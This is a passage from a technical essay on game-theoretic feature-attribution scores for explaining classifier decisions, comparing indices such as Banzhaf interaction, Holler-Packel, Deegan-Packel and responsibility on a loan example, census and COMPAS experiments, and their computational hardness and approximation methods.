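The lenient lender and the simpler lender differ in how Credit and Bank interact, which a single number per feature has no natural way to represent. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that this problem arises even for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated features, whereas it reads the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as being about highly nonlinear models. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

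Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give a score to every set. One of their examples is a program that judges whether a text is favourable. "Not" and "bad" each count against it, but "not bad" counts in its favour, so separate scores for the two words are misleading. They measure the joint effect of features i and j, when the features in T are already present, as

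m(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is what the pair adds beyond the sum of what each feature adds alone. In the three games with equal Shapley values, it is 0 for separate effects, −1 when either change is enough, and 1 when both are needed. The pair score therefore distinguishes the three games, while the single-feature scores do not. For larger sets, the formula adds and subtracts the values of all subsets with the same alternating signs.

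They prove that four axioms single out one way of scoring sets:

1. *Symmetry*: renaming the features does not change the scores.
2. *Generalized 2-efficiency*: if we merge features i and j into one, the merged feature's score, alone or together with any set S of other features, is the sum of the scores that i and j had separately with S.
3. *Limit condition*: the score of the full set is its joint effect when nothing else is present.
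4. *Monotonicity*: if a set's joint effect is at least as large in one game as in another for every T, and larger for some T, its score is larger. If the joint effects are all equal, so are the scores.

The result is the *Banzhaf interaction index*, the average of a set's joint effect over all sets T of the other features. For a single feature, it is the ordinary Banzhaf value. Game theorists had already characterised it using linearity, which monotonicity makes unnecessary here.

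Patel and colleagues defend the merging axiom with the word "isn't", which one program might treat as a single word and another as "is" and "n't". The axiom requires the scores of the two parts to add up to the score of the whole. This is a limited safeguard, because merging two features can change the scores of others. For example, if a decision has a single but-for cause with three members, each member has a Banzhaf score of 1/4. Merging two of them gives a feature with a score of 1/2, as required, but also raises the third member's score to 1/2.

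The paper motivates monotonicity with a model that outputs c·x₁x₂x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. Features 1 and 2 interact more strongly as c grows. But an older measure that uses only the value of the set {1, 2} gives zero for every c, because the output is zero when feature 3 is at its baseline. The Banzhaf interaction index grows with c. The paper gives its value as c, but the definition gives c/2, the average of 0 without feature 3 and c with it.

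Patel and colleagues do not apply the index to the simple game of our original applicant's rejection, but one can, because their theorem covers all games. The result is a reason to be cautious about using the index to find causes.

| Pair | But-for cause? | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Age, Purpose | yes | 0.25 |
| Bank, Credit | yes | 0.25 |
| Age, Credit | yes | −0.25 |
| Age, Bank | yes | −0.25 |
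| Purpose, Credit | no | −0.25 |
| Purpose, Bank | no | −0.25 |

The pair Age and Credit has the same score as the pair Purpose and Credit, even though changing the first pair would get the applicant her loan and changing the second would not. This is because the index averages over cases in which other features have already changed. For example, once Bank may change, either Age or Credit is enough, so the two are substitutes. Someone who reads a positive score as "these two changes work together" and a negative score as "they don't" would miss half of the ways to get the loan.

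Sets also quickly become too numerous to read. Twenty features form 190 pairs and more than a million sets in total, so in practice a user has to stop at pairs or triples. The list of but-for causes is itself an explanation in terms of sets, and for this applicant its four entries are a better answer to her question than the six interaction scores.

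## How do the scores do in tests, and what do they cost to compute?

The six indices can differ sharply on a few invented rules. To find out how much they differ on data about real people, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick computed all six for a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model was a decision tree that checked at most five conditions for each person. It was trained on about 30,000 records from Adult-Income, a widely used set of US census data, and was right about 84% of the time on new records. Because the tree was small and there were few features, the researchers could calculate exact scores for 1,000 people.

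### Agreement on census data

They compared each pair of indices by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. The average similarity was above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 pairs, and Shapley-Shubik and Johnston were almost identical at 0.999. The other three pairs all included Holler-Packel, whose average similarity was 0.868 with Banzhaf, 0.802 with Shapley-Shubik and 0.785 with Johnston.

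When no score is negative, cosine similarity can be high even if the scores differ considerably. For our rejected applicant, all four features have the same responsibility score, while the Shapley-Shubik score for Age is five times that for Purpose. The cosine similarity of these two lists of scores is still 0.905.

A second test measured how well the top few features summarise a decision. A set of features is necessary here if changing those features can flip the decision, and sufficient if holding them fixed guarantees it. The table gives the percentage of people for whom each index's top features passed.

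| Index | Top feature necessary | Top two necessary | Top three sufficient | Top five sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 98.0 | 99.5 | 80.4 | 98.4 |
| Holler-Packel | 30.5 | 79.2 | 40.3 | 87.7 |
| Deegan-Packel | 87.9 | 98.7 | 85.8 | 100 |
| Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Johnston | 98.0 | 98.9 | 86.0 | 100 |
| Best possible choice of features | 98.0 | 100 | 86.2 | 100 |

The last row shows that for 980 of the 1,000 people, some single feature could flip the prediction. Responsibility and the three indices of critical features found such a feature every time, as their definitions guarantee. Holler-Packel missed it for 675 people, because a feature that can flip the decision alone belongs to only one cause, so any feature in two pairs scores higher. Deegan-Packel missed it for 101 people, so its bias towards the number of causes, which the researchers had shown with an invented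 example, affected about a tenth of real cases.

The other indices can differ on necessity only for the 20 people whose prediction could be flipped by changing some pair of features but no single one. Changing responsibility's top two features flipped the prediction for 15 of them, compared with 9 for Shapley-Shubik's. Responsibility did better because the researchers broke ties by the order of the columns in the dataset. For example, seven features tied at 1/2 on responsibility for a self-employed man of 49 with a large capital gain. Age and Employment came first in the dataset, and they happened to form a but-for cause. Shapley-Shubik's top two were Age and Capital Gain, which each belonged to three causes but never to the same one.

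Breaking ties by column order helped responsibility less with three features. Its top three features were sufficient for 80.4% of people, compared with 86.0% for Shapley-Shubik. Averaging over all ways of breaking the ties would have been fairer and might well have removed responsibility's lead at two features.

The 49-year-old's case also shows why a ranking makes poor advice. Two features can each matter a great deal even if changing both together would not change the prediction. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick therefore argue that low necessity does not make Holler-Packel uninformative, and they used its counts to explain why certain sets of features passed or failed. But someone who sees only the top of a Holler-Packel ranking would usually miss the one change that could have altered the prediction.

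### A hidden bias

Biradar and colleagues compared responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel with SHAP and LIME on two datasets: COMPAS risk labels for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the German Credit records of 1,000 loan applicants. Their classifiers relied mainly on race in the first dataset and gender in the second, and were designed to hide this bias from SHAP or LIME. The table gives the percentage of test points for which each method ranked race or gender first.

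| Test | SHAP or LIME | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, against LIME | 0 | 92.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| COMPAS, against SHAP | 41.6 | 94.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| German Credit, against LIME | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| German Credit, against SHAP | 0 | 93 | 87 | 87 |

Responsibility's figures are inflated because features with equal scores shared a rank. In the SHAP test on COMPAS, it ranked race first for 94.6% of defendants, but it also ranked each of two other features first for about 61%. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel singled out race more clearly, ranking each of those two features first for only about 15%.

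The bigger problem is that the methods did not have the same information. Biradar and colleagues computed the three indices from all the minimal sufficient sets of the complete classifier, which requires its full logic. SHAP and LIME used only its outputs on sampled inputs. An auditor with the full logic of classifiers this simple could have found the bias by reading it. The results show that full access protects against a developer who wants to mislead, but not that the axioms helped. Computing exact SHAP scores or the Shapley-Shubik index from the same logic would have shown whether the improvement came from the access or the axioms. Biradar and colleagues compared their scores only with the public SHAP and LIME software, and they left an empirical comparison of the three indices to future work.

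### Tests with people

Neither experiment asked whether anybody understands the scores. Two user studies from 2025 tested related kinds of explanation, though not the cause-based indices themselves.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared several explanation formats, including feature scores, rules, and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would alter the decision. Counterfactuals lowered participants' overall understanding of the interface, and participants understood them less well than feature scores (p = 0.015). Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that rules were hard to understand because they gave no reasoning. These results are mild evidence for giving people scores instead of a bare list of but-for causes, even though the list contains more information.

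*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) studied 41 people over two days of realistic credit applications, after a pilot with 20 online workers. Researchers usually prefer counterfactuals that change the applicant's values as little as possible. The study argues that this can overlook how much effort each change would take for a particular person, and it supports measuring that effort individually. The same criticism applies to responsibility, which counts a new loan purpose and an extra million dollars as one change each.

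### Why exact scores are expensive

With n features, there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, about a million for 20 features and 10¹⁵ for 50. Some methods avoid checking every set in some cases, but there are strong reasons to doubt that any method is fast in every case.

The reasons concern a class of counting problems called *#P* ("sharp P"). A problem in this class asks how many solutions something has, where checking a proposed solution is fast, meaning it takes polynomial time. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, and *#P-complete* if it is also in #P. Since counting solutions reveals whether there are any, a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would prove that P = NP.

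Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick prove that computing the Holler-Packel index is #P-complete and that computing Deegan-Packel or Johnston is #P-hard. Earlier researchers had shown that computing Shapley-Shubik or Banzhaf is #P-complete. All these results hold even when computing the value function v requires no more than adding a few numbers.

A lender that uses points can illustrate the Holler-Packel proof. Suppose an applicant needs 3.5 points and has none. Changing features 1, 2 and 3 would earn her 1, 2 and 3 points respectively, and changing feature 4 would earn her 1 point. Feature 4 belongs to two but-for causes, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. These correspond to the two ways of choosing numbers from 1, 2 and 3 that add up to 3, half their total. The same construction works for any list of whole numbers with an even total. An extra feature like feature 4 is worth one point, the threshold is half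 a point above half the total, and the extra feature's but-for causes correspond exactly to the choices that add up to half the total. Counting those choices is known to be #P-complete. For Deegan-Packel and Johnston, the proof uses lists in which all such choices contain the same number of entries, so the score is the count divided by a known number.

Computing responsibility requires no counting, but it is still hard. Even deciding whether a feature has a responsibility above zero, meaning it belongs to at least one but-for cause, is NP-complete for lenders of this kind.

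These results describe the worst cases. Much faster methods can compute Banzhaf and Deegan-Packel scores in points systems with modest whole numbers, but they do not extend to models in general.

When the model is a black box, v itself can also be hard to compute. Showing that v(S) = 1 takes only one input that flips the decision by changing only features in S, but showing that v(S) = 0 requires ruling out every such input. If S has six features with ten possible values each, there are a million combinations to try, and a balance in dollars has far more than ten values. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick avoided this search by inspecting their decision tree and picking a few values for each feature that could change the tree's output, so their experiment did not treat the model as a black box either. They call computing v for complex models a challenge in its own right.

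Missing a change that flips the decision can lower one feature's score and inflate another's. Suppose that changing Credit alone can flip a decision, but only at values that the search never tries while holding the other features fixed. If a later search over Credit and Bank together happens to flip the decision, {Bank, Credit} will look like a but-for cause, and Bank's score will be too high.

### Sampling sets of features

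When there are too many sets to check, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick draw some at random, each with equal probability. Their estimate of a feature's Holler-Packel score is twice the share of draws that are but-for causes containing the feature. For Deegan-Packel, each such draw is weighted by one divided by the size of the set. For Johnston, a draw counts if the feature is critical in it, and is weighted by one divided by the number of critical features.

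The estimators use the same draws for all features, while earlier methods for Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik took a separate sample for each. With shared draws, the estimates satisfy some of the axioms even when the sample is unrepresentative. A null feature gets zero, and two features with the same causes get the same estimate. If every cause that contains feature A also contains feature B, A's estimate is never higher than B's.

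To keep the error in every score below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

(2/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

sets. With 20 features and ε and δ both 0.05, that is about 5,350 draws. With 100 features it is only about 6,600.

The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds for Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, because their scores can be far smaller than the permitted error of 0.05. Suppose that all 190 pairs of 20 features are but-for causes. Each feature belongs to 19 causes, so its Holler-Packel score is 19/2¹⁹, or about 0.00004, and an estimate of zero would satisfy the guarantee. On average, 5,350 draws would find only about one of the 190 causes, because most random sets have around ten members. Sampling suits Banzhaf and Johnston better, since their scores do not shrink just because a model has more features.

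Responsibility has no unbiased estimate of this kind. The researchers instead take the smallest drawn set in which the feature is critical and report one divided by its size. They guarantee that only a small fraction of all sets would have given the feature a higher score, but small sets are a tiny fraction of all sets. If one of 20 features is the only but-for cause, its responsibility is 1, yet 5,350 draws would typically give an estimate of 1/3 or 1/4. Checking sets in order of size works much better here, because 20 features have only 1,350 sets of one, two or three members, and checking them all gives the exact responsibility of every feature that scores at least 1/3.

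### Enumerating the minimal sets

If the model's logic is available, one can list the minimal sets instead of waiting for random draws to hit them. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, do this with a search based on an algorithm called MARCO, which Biradar and colleagues also used. The search relies on the fact that a sufficient set shares at least one feature with every but-for cause. It repeats three steps:

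1. Propose a set of features to change that shares a feature with every minimal sufficient set found so far, and has no member to spare.
2. Check whether changing those features can flip the decision. If it can, the proposed set is a but-for cause.
3. If it cannot, the features outside the proposed set are sufficient. Drop them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient, to get a new minimal sufficient set.

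For our rejected applicant, the search starts with no sufficient sets, so it first proposes changing nothing. The rejection stands, so all four features together are sufficient. Dropping Age leaves {Purpose, Bank, Credit}. Proposing to change Purpose alone can then lead to {Age, Bank}, and proposing to change Bank alone can lead to {Age, Credit}. The four remaining proposals are the four but-for causes. After seven rounds, the search has found every minimal sufficient set and every but-for cause.

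Checking whether a change can flip the decision takes the most computation. A program called a solver has to prove that no input flips it, which requires a complete logical description of the model. Researchers have written such descriptions for neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees, but the method does not scale well to large models. For a few simple types of model, such as naive Bayes classifiers, finding one minimal sufficient set takes only polynomial time.

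*Formal feature attribution* scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. Our applicant has three such sets, so Age, Credit and Bank each score 2/3 and Purpose scores 1/3. The weighted version divides one point equally among each set's members, then averages over the sets. Age scores 1/3, Credit and Bank score 5/18 each, and Purpose scores 1/9.

Within one decision, these scores rank features the same way Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel do, which is why Biradar and colleagues equate them. But dividing by the number of sets can lower a feature's score when other features gain sets of their own, so both versions violate minimal monotonicity, as the rescaled indices do.

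In an example from Yu and colleagues, a small ensemble of trees predicts a low income for a separated man who has a bachelor's degree and works at most 40 hours a week in sales. The minimal sufficient sets are {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, so Education scores 1, and Hours and Status each score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave a nonzero score to Relationship, which is in neither set, and neither method ranked Education first. This comparison uses the minimal sufficient sets as its standard, so someone who wants to explain why a prediction differs from the average need not accept it.

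Calculating the attributions is #P-hard even when the but-for causes have already been listed and every cause is a pair, as Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*. To see why, suppose a decision has N minimal sufficient sets, and we add a feature, Guarantor, that forms a but-for cause with each of the others. Each minimal sufficient set that contains Guarantor consists of Guarantor and one of the old sets, and the only one without Guarantor contains all the other features. Guarantor therefore belongs to N of the N + 1 minimal sufficient sets, so its attribution is N/(N + 1), which for our applicant would be 3/4. We could work out N from this attribution, and counting the minimal sufficient sets is #P-complete when the causes are pairs, so calculating the attribution is #P-hard. The preprint uses a longer construction that miscounts the sets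 in some cases, but this simpler one gives the same theorem.

Users can stop the search early and calculate scores from the sets found so far. Proposing candidates for but-for causes quickly produces varied sufficient sets as a by-product, but later most candidates turn out to be causes and few new sufficient sets appear. The 2023 method of Yu, Farr and colleagues starts this way and switches to searching for sufficient sets directly when the rate of discovery drops. The sets found first are not a random sample, so early scores have no error bound, unlike scores from the sampling method.

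A complete list can also mislead if some features constrain others, because the solver considers every combination of values, including those that never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints can produce a very large number of redundant minimal sufficient sets. For example, if two credit reports always agree and either good report secures a loan, each report is a minimal sufficient set, although both explain the same acceptances. Cooper and Amgoud discard such duplicates by comparing which cases each set explains. Formal feature attribution weights every minimal set equally, which distorts the scores where redundant sets are common. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies the method to simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, nevertheless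 calls it an unbiased measure of influence.

### Faster do-Shapley values

Do-Shapley values, which credit a feature with effects that spread through a causal graph, ordinarily require an estimate for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Jung and colleagues' original approach also needed a separate formula for each subset, with its own statistical models. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* replaces these formulas and models with a single trained model of the whole causal system, which can simulate an intervention on any subset.

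Many interventions are redundant. When a second agency copies the first credit report and the lender reads only the copy, setting both reports has the same effect as setting the copy alone, so three values of v are enough instead of four. In a chain of 20 features where each affects only the next and the last affects the outcome, 21 values are enough instead of 1,048,576.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* finds all the non-redundant sets and calculates exact scores in time proportional to their number. If there are too many, it estimates the scores from a fixed number of queries, none equivalent to an earlier one. Across causal graphs learned from 156 datasets, the number of distinct sets was often well below 2ⁿ. The method also shortens the check on whether the data can determine the scores, because checking each feature separately is enough.

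How much time this saves depends on the graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations* tested its version of the shortcut on random graphs with up to 20 features. When one in ten possible arrows was present, it removed up to about 90% of the evaluations. On a problem with 100 features, it reduced the running time only from 26 minutes to 21. If every feature affects the outcome directly, no set of features is redundant, so the shortcuts save nothing. This is usually the case when explaining a lender's model that uses every field on its form. The shortcuts are more useful for explaining real outcomes, such as repayment, or models that use only a few of the variables in the graph. Both methods take the causal graph as given, so they produce wrong scores if the graph is wrong.

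### Making cost an axiom

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, take a different approach, which is to change the axioms until they lead to a score that is cheap to compute. They use the value function of marginal SHAP but look only at its extremes. Each feature first gets the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last:

bᵢ = ½[v({i}) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N∖{i})].

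These amounts usually don't add up to the required total, v(N) − v(∅). ESENSC divides the difference equally among the features with at least one of the two effects nonzero, and gives the others zero. For n features, it needs 2n + 2 values of v. With 20 features, that is 42 values, compared with 1,048,576 for exact SHAP.

Five axioms single out this score when there are at least four features. Two of them are familiar: efficiency, with the total v(N) − v(∅), and the dummy axiom. The other three are new here:

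- *Restricted differential marginality*: if the difference between what two features add is the same in two games, so is the difference between their scores, provided that the same features share the remainder in both games and these two are among them.
- *Pairwise interaction splitting*: if features interact only in pairs, each pair shares its joint effect equally.
- *Information parsimony*: the scores depend on at most 2n + 2 of the values of v.

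SHAP satisfies all five axioms except the limit on information, which has nothing to do with causation. Hiraki and colleagues prove that, with three or more features, any score satisfying the other four axioms must use at least 2n + 2 values. This gives a reason for the limit's exact form, which may otherwise look chosen to fit their score, ESENSC. ESENSC uses the fewest values that those four axioms allow.

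The values ESENSC leaves out can matter a great deal. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate interactions that appear only in sets of intermediate size, and our applicant's rejection is an extreme case. In the simple game of her but-for causes, no feature adds anything when it comes first, because no single change gets her the loan, or when it comes last, because any three changes are enough. Every feature is therefore inactive and ESENSC is undefined. If the lender deletes the last two of its four rules, ESENSC gives Age a score of 1 and every other feature zero, although Purpose and Credit each belong to a but-for cause. Hiraki and colleagues designed the score for averaged outputs, where exact zeros are less common.

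The tests of ESENSC used California house prices, with a neural network and an ensemble of trees as the models. The data have eight features, and columns of random noise were added to make larger problems. With up to 16 features, where exact SHAP scores could still be computed, ESENSC came close to them in size and ranking, and was often closer than widely used approximations. Its running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of features, up to 512. But noise columns create few interactions of the kind that ESENSC ignores, and agreement with SHAP is a merit only where SHAP is the right measure to use. The two methods always give the same scores when there are only two features, so ESENSC also gives Bank −1/8 for the applicant with high credit at the lender that accepts either high credit or a large balance.
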